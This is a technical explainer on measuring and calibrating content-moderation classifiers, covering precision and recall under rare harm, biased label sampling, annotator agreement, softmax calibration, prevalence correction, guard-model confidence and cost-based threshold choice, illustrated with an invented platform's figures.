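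The large differences between subreddits are unlikely to be chance. r/politics removes a far smaller share of its attacks than r/legaladvice appears to, though part of that gap may arise because r/legaladvice moderators remove many off-topic comments, which the upper-bound calculation counts as attacks. The smaller differences, such as the one between r/AskReddit and r/wow, could easily be chance.

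### When only flagged or reported posts have labels

Using labels from routine moderation as a test set costs nothing extra, but it tends to overstate recall because most of those labels belong to posts that the classifier flagged. Suppose the invented platform knew only about the 2,400 harmful posts above its loose threshold. It would leave the 600 missed posts out of the denominator, so recall would appear to be 100% instead of 80% at the loose threshold and 50% instead of 40% at the strict one.

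User reports turn up some posts that the classifier missed, but people report only what they see and object to. A slur that would probably be reported if aimed at a stranger in a public thread may draw no reports in a group whose members agree with it. If reported posts are also the more blatant ones, recall measured on them will be too high. Wei and colleagues see a case for reporting recall on posts that users have notified to the platform, since platforms are legally expected to review them, but warn that anyone can flag content maliciously or without a concrete reason. Recall on these posts describes how the platform handles complaints and should be labeled that way.

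Unequal selection does not bias the estimates if the platform corrects for each post's known chance of selection. The standard correction is to weight each labelled item by one divided by that chance, as described in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026), a master's thesis that simulates the search for counterfeit listings on a marketplace. If moderators label every flagged post and a random 1% of the others, each label from the second group counts 100 times. Weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of selection. To estimate recall, a platform therefore has to send some low-scoring posts to moderators at random, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

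The same warning applies to labels gathered for training. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023), Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI describe choosing some posts for labelling at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain. Only 0.017% of their sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, and targeted selection found up to 22 times as many examples of rare categories. Targeted selection makes the training set better, but to use the same posts as a test set, evaluators would need to weight them or keep only the random part.

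Some methods estimate the curve without labels for harmless posts. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) does this from a set of known positives and many unlabelled cases. The share of known positives ranked above a threshold estimates recall, and precision is then recall × prevalence / flagged share. In a test where about half the cases were positive, the estimates closely matched the true curves, but the uncertainty was wider for precision-recall curves than for ROC curves, particularly at low recall. Estimated precision is proportional to the assumed prevalence, so if the invented platform assumed 0.6% instead of 0.3%, its estimated precision at the loose threshold would double to 39%. The known positives also have to resemble the unknown ones, and there is little reason to expect this when they come from user reports.

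### When annotators disagree

HateDay's annotators were unanimous on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are so plainly neutral that annotators could agree on them while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Cohen's kappa and its extension to several annotators, Fleiss' kappa, correct for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two reviewers who each mark 5% of posts as breaking the rules would agree on 90.5% of posts by chance. If they actually agree on 95.25%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, so kappa is 0.50.

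That was the overall kappa in the 2026 audit. Tonneau and colleagues report kappas from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is wider for scam labels, with raw agreement above 97% and an average kappa across languages of 0.25.

Markov and colleagues abandoned raw agreement for the same reason when checking their annotators' work. For each category, an auditor relabeled ten examples that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%, and the team calculated F1 from these. This is a sensible way to notice that annotators have misunderstood a category, but it is a rough measurement. Even ten correct labels out of ten have a Wilson interval that starts at 72%, and the audit excludes harmful examples that both the annotator and the model missed.

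When harmful posts are rare, even a low rate of labelling error can make measured recall much too low. Suppose a single reviewer recognises 90% of harmful posts and wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless ones as harmful. In the sample of 20,000, the reviewer would mark about 154 posts as harmful, of which 100 are harmless. If those errors are unrelated to the classifier's scores, the classifier will have flagged almost none of the 100, so nearly all of them would count as misses. Measured recall at the loose threshold would then be 29% instead of 80%.

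Leipus corrects prevalence for reviewer error by subtracting the reviewer's false-positive rate from the share marked harmful, then dividing by the difference between the reviewer's true-positive and false-positive rates. Here that is (0.77% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), which recovers 0.3%. The result is sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate. Using 0.6% instead of 0.5% would give 0.19%.

Having more people review the few posts that matter is safer. With three independent reviewers and a majority vote, the 100 wrong labels would fall to one or two. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because reviewers tend to mislabel the same ambiguous posts. A second review of every post that anyone marks as harmful, as in the audit, takes little time because there are so few of them.

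### How the vote rule moves the curve

With several reviewers, the platform needs a rule for turning votes into one label, and the choice of rule can greatly change how many posts count as harmful. Among 80,000 tweets in the audit, 955 were scams if one annotator's vote was enough, 148 if two had to agree, and 34 if all three did. Annotators agreed more about adult content, where the counts were 2,037, 1,268 and 797. They also disagreed about hate speech. Of 423 hateful tweets that the audit sorts by votes, 103 were flagged by all three annotators, 151 by two and 169 by only one.

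The next table applies roughly those proportions to the invented platform's sample. The scores and thresholds stay the same, and only the vote rule changes.

| A post is harmful if marked by | Harmful posts | Loose: precision | Loose: recall | Strict: precision | Strict: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer | 100 | 27% | 66% | 82% | 28% |
| At least two reviewers | 60 | 19% | 80% | 71% | 40% |
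| All three reviewers | 24 | 9% | 92% | 41% | 58% |

A stricter rule cannot raise precision at a given threshold, because the classifier flags the same posts and fewer of them count as harmful. Recall may rise or fall. It rises in this example because the classifier finds clear cases more easily than disputed ones. HateDay suggests that this is realistic, since hateful tweets outside the best models' top 1% of scores were significantly more likely to be disputed than hateful tweets in general.

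Which of the three rules is best depends on how the platform uses the classifier. A platform that removes posts automatically might reasonably count only clear violations as harmful, while one that selects posts for review might want to include anything a reviewer could object to. But a company could raise its reported precision from 71% to 82% by changing only the rule.

### What a report should contain

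In an informal search, Anglin found that fewer than half of the psychology articles reporting precision, recall or F1 for large language models gave any measure of uncertainty. A report should at least give intervals, but these mean little without the number of harmful examples, the prevalence, and how the evaluators chose the posts. The report should also state the vote rule, for the reason given above.

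A report should include the threshold for each pair of precision and recall values and show which thresholds the platform intends to use for which actions, so that readers can connect the values to what the platform does. It should also include results by language and type of harm, because a pooled figure can hide a group for which the classifier barely works. If it includes average precision, it should include the name and version of the software used, because packages calculate average precision differently.

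The platform should also choose its thresholds before it looks at the test results. If a threshold has a true precision of 70% and flags ten posts in the sample, there is a 15% chance that nine or more of them will be harmful. An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same posts and keeps the best-looking one is likely to pick one that did well partly by luck. Choosing the threshold on one sample and measuring its precision on another removes this bias.

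The report for the invented platform could look like this, with a score of 0.70 as the loose threshold and 0.95 as the strict one. Ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling method | 20,000 posts drawn at random from everything published in one month, before any removals |
| Harmful examples | 60 |
| Prevalence | 0.30% (0.23–0.39%) |
| Label rule | Harmful if at least two of three reviewers agree |
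| Intended use | Human review from 0.70; automatic removal from 0.95 if precision is at least 95% |
| Thresholds fixed | On an earlier sample, before the test |
| At 0.70 | Precision 19% (15–25%), recall 80% (68–88%) |
| At 0.95 | Precision 71% (54–83%), recall 40% (29–53%) |
| Recall at 0.70, by language | English 34 of 40, 85% (71–93%); Spanish 14 of 20, 70% (48–85%) |
| Recall at 0.70, by harm | Hate speech 27 of 36, 75% (59–86%); threats 21 of 24, 88% (69–96%) |

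The platform should not remove posts automatically at a threshold of 0.95, because precision there is at best about 83%, well short of the required 95%. Sixty harmful posts are enough to settle that question, the most important one here, but too few to show whether the classifier misses a larger share of harmful posts in Spanish than in English. Although the measured gap is 15 points, the Spanish figure is based on only 20 posts, so the next round of labelling should concentrate on Spanish posts.

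## When a softmax score can be read as a probability

In the invented platform's report, only 71% of posts scoring above the strict threshold of 0.95 are harmful, and 19% of those scoring above the loose threshold of 0.70. If the scores were probabilities of harm, these shares would be at least 95% and 70%. The scores therefore cannot be read as probabilities, although they rank posts well enough to be useful.

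A softmax score can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, meaning that of all the posts scored p, a share p is harmful. With calibrated scores, the precision at any threshold is the average score of the posts above it, so a platform could estimate precision without labelling any posts. Softmax always produces scores between 0 and 1, but that does not make them calibrated.

### From logits to scores

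A classifier's raw outputs, its logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

Score for a class = e^(logit of that class) / sum of e^(logit) over all classes

Suppose a model gives a post these three logits:

| Class | Logit | e^logit | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.49 |
| Offensive | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.40 |
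| Neutral | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 15.09 | 1.00 |

The scores depend only on the gaps between the logits. Adding 10 to all three would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the scores unchanged.

With two classes, softmax reduces to a simpler function called the sigmoid. Write h for the harmful logit and n for the harmless one, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^h:

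Score for harmful = e^h / (e^h + e^n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = h − n

A gap z of 0 gives a score of 0.50, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Solving for the gap gives z = ln(score / (1 − score)), the logarithm of the odds. Most methods for correcting scores adjust z and then convert it back to a score.

### The largest class is also a threshold

Classifiers often report whichever class has the highest score. With two classes, this amounts to a threshold of 0.50, even if nobody at the platform chose it. That threshold would be sensible if the scores were calibrated and a wrongful removal mattered as much as a missed harmful post.

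With three classes, choosing the class with the highest score doesn't set a fixed threshold for hateful posts. The post in the table counts as hateful with a score of 0.49. A post with 0.34 for hateful and 0.33 for each of the other classes would also count, but one with 0.49 for hateful and 0.50 for offensive would not. The result also depends on how the classes are divided. If the platform merged "offensive" and "neutral" by adding their scores, the combined class would have 0.51, and the post in the table would no longer count as hateful.

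A default rule can put a model at a very strange operating point. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which take instructions in ordinary language but return a choice, a probability or a score instead of generated text. For one test, they used HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, left out the hateful posts, and asked the models to separate the offensive posts from the normal ones.

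When Laya had to choose between the two labels, it had 72.3% precision at 6.1% recall. When it gave the probability that a post was offensive, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.5, it had 48.5% precision at 70.1% recall on the same posts. A platform that saw only the first result might think Laya was a cautious classifier suited to automatic removal, while one that saw only the second might think it was suited to selecting posts for review.

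It is probably suited to neither. About 42% of the posts were offensive, so flagging at random would give about 42% precision, and 48.5% is only slightly better. The AUROC of Laya's probabilities was only 0.60. The cautious result implies a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same at the invented platform's 0.3% prevalence, precision would be about 1%.

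### Why numbers that sum to one need not be calibrated

Doubling the three logits in the first table changes the scores from 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11 to 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. Both sets sum to one and rank the classes in the same order, but they imply different rates of hateful content among such posts, so at most one set can be right. Softmax scores sum to one whatever the logits are, so checking whether they are calibrated requires comparing them with the posts' labels.

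Training pushes scores somewhat towards calibration. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(score given to the correct label). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that the expected value of this loss is lowest when the scores are the true probabilities. But a network trains on a limited number of examples, and once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can lower the training loss further by giving its answers higher scores. In one of the paper's training runs on images, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during a phase when cross-entropy on those images got worse, which means the scores became less accurate as probabilities even though more of the labels were correct.

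Ranking and calibration can also move in opposite directions for other reasons. Before Laya scored each Bluesky post, Mazzoni and Failla gave it five similar posts and the moderators' decisions on them. Its AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.72, but its probabilities became much less accurate. With these examples, it classified about 77% of the posts as unsafe, although only 30% were.

### Reliability diagrams and overconfidence

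A reliability diagram shows how closely a classifier's scores match the observed share of harmful posts. You group labelled posts by score, such as 0.0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot the share of harmful posts in each group against the group's average score. If the classifier is calibrated, the points follow the diagonal. If posts with an average score of 0.90 are harmful only 60% of the time, the point falls below the diagonal, and the classifier is overconfident about harm.

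Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (posts in group / all posts) × |share harmful − average score|

Research on neural networks usually applies the formula to confidence instead, which is the score of the class the model chose, and compares that score with the share of choices that were correct. A post scored 0.01 for harm then counts as a "harmless" prediction with 99% confidence.

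Guo and colleagues used this version and found an ECE of 4% to 10% for most of the image and text classifiers they tested. On a test with 100 image categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer design from the 1990s. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. The researchers linked the problem to larger networks and changes in training methods, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

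Recent results are more mixed than those from 2017. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models, which screen messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Two of the best classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence than a new model, LLaDA-Guard, whose average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%. Guard models can avoid overconfidence, though. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard model that produces a probability without first writing out reasoning.

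Calibration also depends on both the model and the posts it is used on. Jev's probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.0% on the Bluesky posts and 33.2% on HateXplain, where it labelled 81% of posts offensive. Jev also reports a separate confidence in its choices. When it had access to similar past cases, its choices with a confidence of at least 0.8 were correct 94.3% of the time on Bluesky and 74.9% of the time on HateXplain. A company that had checked this cut-off only on the Bluesky posts would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of those choices on HateXplain.

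### Why a low calibration error can hide a bad threshold

On a platform where harm is rare, almost every post scores near zero, and ECE weights each group by its size. The table shows a possible set of scores for the invented platform's million posts.

| Score | Posts | Average score | Share harmful | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 987,630 | 0.002 | 0.06% | 0.14 points |
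| 0.70 to 0.95 | 10,671 | 0.80 | 11% | 0.73 points |
| 0.95 and above | 1,699 | 0.98 | 71% | 0.05 points |

The total ECE is 0.9%, which would look very good beside the results for guard models, even though posts in the middle group have an average score of 0.80 and only 11% of them are harmful. That 69-point gap adds only about 0.7 points to the total because the group contains about 1% of posts. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every post a score of 0.003 has an ECE of zero, since 0.3% of posts are harmful, but it can't distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones.

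Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group. It would reveal the gap in the middle group, although a group with only a few labelled posts can have a large gap by chance. *Safety Reconstructed* measures the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. That is closer to what a moderator worries about, but on a real platform it could still be tiny despite a large share of wrongful removals.

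It is better to check calibration near the threshold. Suppose a platform wants to use a threshold of 0.90. Moderators label 100 random posts with scores between 0.88 and 0.92 and find that 25 are harmful. The 95% Wilson interval is 18% to 34%, so 100 labels are enough to show that a score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance of harm. This check measures the share of harmful posts among those that a small change in the threshold would add or remove. Precision is usually higher than this share because it averages over all posts above the threshold.

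### Correcting a score for a different prevalence

A classifier can have perfectly calibrated scores on its test set and badly inflated ones on the platform, because a score's meaning depends on prevalence. Let L be how many times more likely a harmful post is to receive a given score than a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post with this score is harmful are L times the odds of harm before anyone sees the score. On the test set and on the platform, that gives:

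Test probability / (1 − test probability) = L × test prevalence / (1 − test prevalence)

True probability / (1 − true probability) = L × platform prevalence / (1 − platform prevalence)

Dividing the second line by the first removes L:

True odds = test odds × (platform prevalence odds / test prevalence odds)

A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 on a balanced test set, where the prevalence odds are 1. On the invented platform, 3 in 1,000 posts are harmful, so the prevalence odds are 3 to 997. Multiplying 9 by 3/997 gives odds of about 0.027 for a post with that score on the platform, which is a probability of 2.6%.

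| Score, calibrated on balanced data | At 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 23% |
| 0.997 | 97% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 75% |

If a classifier is calibrated on balanced data, a post needs a score of about 0.997 to be as likely harmful as not on a platform where 0.3% of posts are harmful. Scores that are almost the same can therefore correspond to very different probabilities on the platform. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the correction for prevalence in medical predictions and notes that an error in the log-odds keeps its size when prevalence changes, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. A model that gives 0.999 where it should give 0.99 is wrong by less than one percentage point on balanced data, but by 52 points after the correction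 for 0.3% prevalence.

In log-odds, the correction adds the same number to every post's z: ln(3/997), or −5.81, for a move from balanced data to 0.3% prevalence. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) applies a separate shift to each group of people. In moderation, the groups could be countries. At HateDay's prevalences, a score of 0.99 calibrated on balanced data would mean a 63% chance of hate speech in India and 17% in Kenya.

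With more than two classes, you multiply each class's score by its new share of posts divided by its old share, then rescale the results to sum to one. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* (2026) gives this formula. Suppose the post with scores of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11 came from a model calibrated on equal numbers of hateful, offensive and neutral posts. If the platform has 0.3% hateful, 3% offensive and 96.7% neutral posts, the corrected scores are 0.012, 0.10 and 0.89, so the post is most likely neutral.

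#### What has to stay the same

The correction assumes that only prevalence has changed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) defines this kind of change as one in which the mix of classes differs but the distribution of content within each class stays the same. L is then the same in the test set and on the platform, so it cancels out. On social media L often differs between the two, because a platform's harmless posts include many more near-misses than a test set's do.

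Suppose 9.9% of harmful posts and 0.1% of ordinary harmless ones score about 0.99, so L is 99. If 3% of the platform's harmless posts are offensive, and 2% of those also score about 0.99, L falls to about 63. A post with that score then has a 16% chance of being harmful, instead of the 23% that the formula gives.

The formula also needs the old prevalence, which can be hard to determine. *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature* warns that a model may not have learned the exact proportions in its training data. For a general-purpose language model, those proportions may not be known at all. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* therefore works out an "implicit prior", the mix of classes that would be consistent with the model's own probabilities.

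If the platform's prevalence is unknown, one method estimates it from unlabelled posts. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts with the old prevalence, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. The method works only if the scores were calibrated to begin with, and at 0.3% prevalence a small error in the scores of harmless posts could make the estimate badly wrong.

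Labels from a random sample are safer. The platform's report estimated prevalence at 0.23% to 0.39% from a sample of 20,000 posts, so a post scored 0.99 would have a 19% to 28% chance of being harmful. Another option, from *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), is to shift every score's log-odds by the single amount that makes the average score in a small labelled sample equal the share of positives in it. This doesn't require knowing the old prevalence, but it only ensures that the average is right, and scores near the threshold may still be wrong.

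With two classes, none of these shifts changes the order of the posts, so the precision-recall curve stays the same. A platform that chooses its threshold from a curve measured on its own posts therefore needs the correction only if it wants to interpret the threshold as a probability, or to apply the same rule, such as "at least 90% likely", in different countries.

### Class weights and resampling

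Engineers who train a classifier on rare harm often rebalance the training data. They may discard most of the harmless posts (undersampling), repeat the harmful ones (oversampling), or give each harmful post more weight in the loss. All three make harm look more common than it is, so the scores need the same correction as scores from a balanced test set.

If each harmful post is given a weight of 100 in training, a model that fits the weighted data perfectly will give odds 100 times too high. A score of 0.90, which implies odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to true odds of 9 to 100, or a probability of 8.3%. Keeping only one in 100 harmless posts has the same effect on the odds, but it also discards harmless posts that closely resemble harmful ones, which the model could have learned from.

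Rebalancing the training data often has little benefit. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class from real ones. In one set of experiments it covers, models trained with undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE all strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class, with no gain in AUROC. They found more of the rare cases, but moving the threshold had the same effect. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) found that rebalancing commonly harmed calibration on real medical data without making models better at telling the classes apart.

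How much resampling damages calibration depends on the method and on how rare the class is. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared methods on five datasets, using models built from many decision trees. SMOTE raised ECE by only 0.9 percentage points, and its gains in ranking typically outweighed that increase. Undersampling was far more harmful. On a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, it raised ECE from 0.8% to 39.5%, partly because so few training examples remained. Harmful posts are even rarer on the invented platform, which has 332 harmless posts for every harmful one.

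The prevalence formula corrected the scores after undersampling but not after SMOTE. The formula assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless posts change. This holds when harmless posts are discarded at random, but SMOTE's artificial posts also change what a harmful example looks like. Refitting the scores on real labels reduced ECE by up to 66% in these experiments. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which refitting could not always correct the miscalibration.

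### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

When the prevalence formula isn't enough, a platform can learn a correction from labelled posts that the classifier did not train on. The three usual methods adjust the classifier's scores without retraining it.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before softmax. A T above 1 moves the scores away from 0 and 1, and a T below 1 moves them closer. You choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled posts. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Isotonic regression, though far more flexible, only cut it to 5.0%. On news articles, the reduction from temperature scaling was smaller, from 8.0% to 4.1%.

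Platt scaling uses two numbers, a and b, and with two classes its formula is:

New score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is zero. For rare harm, b matters a great deal because it shifts every post's log-odds by the same amount, just as the prevalence correction does. Without that shift, a score of 0.50 stays at 0.50 and a score of 0.90 stays above 0.50, whatever the value of T. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct a score of 0.90 if the true probability of harm at that score is 2.6%.

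Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of harm. It fits a staircase that comes as close as possible to the labels without ever stepping down. Applied to the ten labelled posts used earlier to draw a curve, it gives these results:

| Original scores | Labels, from the highest score down | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 1.00 |
| 0.93, 0.88, 0.81 | harmless, harmful, harmful | 0.67 |
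| 0.74, 0.66, 0.52 | harmless, harmless, harmful | 0.33 |
| 0.40, 0.25, 0.08 | all harmless | 0.00 |

The ten different scores have become four, and posts on the same step are tied, so the curve has fewer operating points. The top step is also assigned a probability of 1 based on a single post. Thousands of posts would give more and smaller steps, but with only 60 harmful ones, the steps near the removal threshold would still be based on very little evidence. Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it is probably safer for a sample of that size, as long as a smooth curve describes the error reasonably well.

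All three methods also need labelled posts that resemble those on the platform, with harmful posts either at their true prevalence or weighted to match it. A correction learned on a balanced sample, where half the posts are harmful, will overestimate the probability of harm on a platform where harm is rare.

#### What happens to the precision-recall curve

With two classes, temperature scaling changes the scores but not the order of the posts, so each old threshold has a new one that selects the same posts. At a temperature T of 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, so the posts that scored above 0.90 now score above 0.75. Platt scaling also keeps the order as long as the slope a is positive.

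With three classes, temperature scaling can put posts in a different order. The two posts below have the same hateful logit but different rivals.

| | Logits: hateful, offensive, neutral | Hateful score, T = 1 | Hateful score, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 4, 3, −6 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Post B | 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Post B ranks higher before scaling and post A ranks higher afterwards. A higher temperature shrinks every gap between logits, which shifts probability towards the competing classes. Post B has two strong competing classes and post A has only one, so post B's score drops below post A's. The class with the highest score stays the same for every post, so accuracy doesn't change, and an engineer who checks only accuracy will miss the reordering. The precision-recall curve for hateful posts may have changed, though, so the platform has to measure it again.

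### Scores from language models

A language model can classify posts without special training, but it outputs text instead of one logit per class. Engineers can use its answer directly, read the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens, or prompt it for a confidence estimate.

A model that answers only yes or no gives one operating point, as GPT-5.1 did in the audit of Twitter, and that point can be a poor one. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three small language models on implicit hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They first gave the models one sentence at a time, and described recall as often above 85% and precision as often below 30%. Recall was above 85% in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Precision was below 30% in only two of them, both on toxic comments, and between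 43% and 59% in the others.

Llama 3 had 98.4% recall and 28.4% precision on the toxic comment dataset, in which 10.8% of comments were toxic. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser balanced the dataset so that half the comments were toxic, its precision was 76.4%. Its false-positive rate was about 30%, so at 0.3% prevalence its precision would be roughly 1%. The prompt told the models to answer no if they were unsure, but this evidently did not keep them from wrongly flagging many comments.

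The researchers then put many sentences into one prompt and asked the models to identify the harmful ones by number. The models now flagged about the right number of sentences but often picked the wrong ones, and recall fell as the prompts grew longer. An estimate can therefore be right on average and still be a bad guide to individual posts. Newer and larger models may do better at this task.

#### Probabilities of the answer words

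Before a language model generates a word, it computes a logit for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If the model is meant to answer "safe" or "unsafe", engineers can apply softmax to the logits of those two words alone. The result is a score that can take almost any value between 0 and 1.

The score is still only a probability about words. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a 30% chance of coming next, "safe" 10%, and all other words 60%. Leaving out the other words gives "unsafe" a score of 0.75, even though the model was most likely to write something else. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) restricted their models to a fixed answer format, so the two words usually had nearly all the probability between them.

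Stated confidence, where the model writes a number from 0 to 100, works much worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on nine safety benchmarks, using the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows average recall with the false-positive rate limited to 1%.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
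|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer words | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

When the model did not use reasoning, recall based on stated confidence was zero on five of the nine benchmarks. The two kinds of score mostly ranked the examples similarly, but the model stated only a few different confidence values, so many examples were tied and no threshold could single out the clearest cases.

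#### Reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

In *Reasoning's Razor*, reasoning made the models more accurate overall but less useful at strict thresholds. A version of Llama 3 with extra training on safety examples had 40.0% recall at a 1% false-positive rate when it answered directly, and 13.8% when it reasoned first. When the researchers stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and recorded the score, the probability of "unsafe" for one harmless message rose from 9% to 99%. By the end of its reasoning, the model's mistakes had the same extreme scores as its correct answers.

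Na found an even clearer case in a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, where 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. The usual corrections can't help with such scores, because temperature scaling and the prevalence formula both leave an exact 0 or 1 unchanged, and no method that adjusts scores one by one can separate tied posts.

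Asking a model several times and averaging the answers recovered some of the lost detail in Song and Lee's video tests. This would probably help less here, since repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of the guard model's verdicts on text. Chegini and colleagues had more success averaging the score from direct answers with the score after reasoning. On a related task, detecting false statements in answers, that average matched or beat the better of the two scores on most datasets.

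#### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 benchmarks, using the probabilities of the answer words. It left out commercial moderation services, whose scores cannot simply be taken as probabilities. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for messages to chatbots (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). In several models, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%.

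A classifier could perform well and still be poorly calibrated. On messages designed to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error of 34.9%. The scores could also depend on a single word. The first version of Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the input was only a blank space, but 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe", which is harmless by itself.

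Temperature scaling helped less than it had in 2017. Liu and colleagues chose T on one benchmark and applied it to the others, as a platform without its own labels might do. For replies, the average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points in eight of the nine models and rose by 3.1 points in MD-Judge. After scaling, every model's average ECE was above 14%. The benchmarks differ in their share of harmful content, and a temperature cannot correct for that. By contrast, a single temperature lowered the ECE of the directly scored guard model in Na's study from 4.3% to 1.5%.

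These benchmarks consist of chatbot conversations and contain far more harm than a social network, so their ECE figures don't carry over to posts, though the practical benefit of calibration probably does. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that classifies a case when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. With training that improved the model's calibration, a threshold chosen on development data still worked on new kinds of input. Without that training, the model was accurate on the cases it classified, but it would have referred most cases.

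## How to choose the threshold

Choosing a threshold means deciding which errors matter more, and you can't settle that by measuring the classifier. The table divides the invented platform's million posts into bands by raw score. The share of harmful posts in each band is also the score that a calibrated classifier would give those posts. The last two columns show precision and recall if the platform flags a given band and everything above it.

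| Raw score | Posts | Harmful posts | Calibrated score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 and above | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 98.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.99 to 0.995 | 200 | 192 | 0.96 | 97.0% | 12.9% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 200 | 186 | 0.93 | 95.7% | 19.1% |
| 0.97 to 0.98 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 92.0% | 21.5% |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 999 | 556 | 0.56 | 70.6% | 40% |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 10,671 | 1,200 | 0.11 | 19.4% | 80% |
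| Below 0.70 | 987,630 | 600 | 0.0006 | 0.3% | 100% |

Four common rules give four different thresholds for these posts.

| Rule | Raw threshold | Posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss | 0.98 | 600 | 26 | 2,426 |
| Precision of at least 90% | 0.97 | 700 | 56 | 2,356 |
| Highest F1 | 0.95 | 1,699 | 499 | 1,800 |
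| Recall of at least 80% | 0.70 | 12,370 | 9,970 | 600 |

### Weighing the costs of the two errors

The cost rule requires calibrated scores and a judgement of how bad each error is. If a post has probability p of being harmful, removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed harmful post. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the point at which removal becomes the better choice:

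Remove if p ≥ cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. If a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, as it might be for a credible threat, the threshold is 0.2. Only the ratio matters, so a platform doesn't need to put a monetary value on either error. If the harm from both errors grows in proportion to a post's audience, the threshold is the same for popular and obscure posts.

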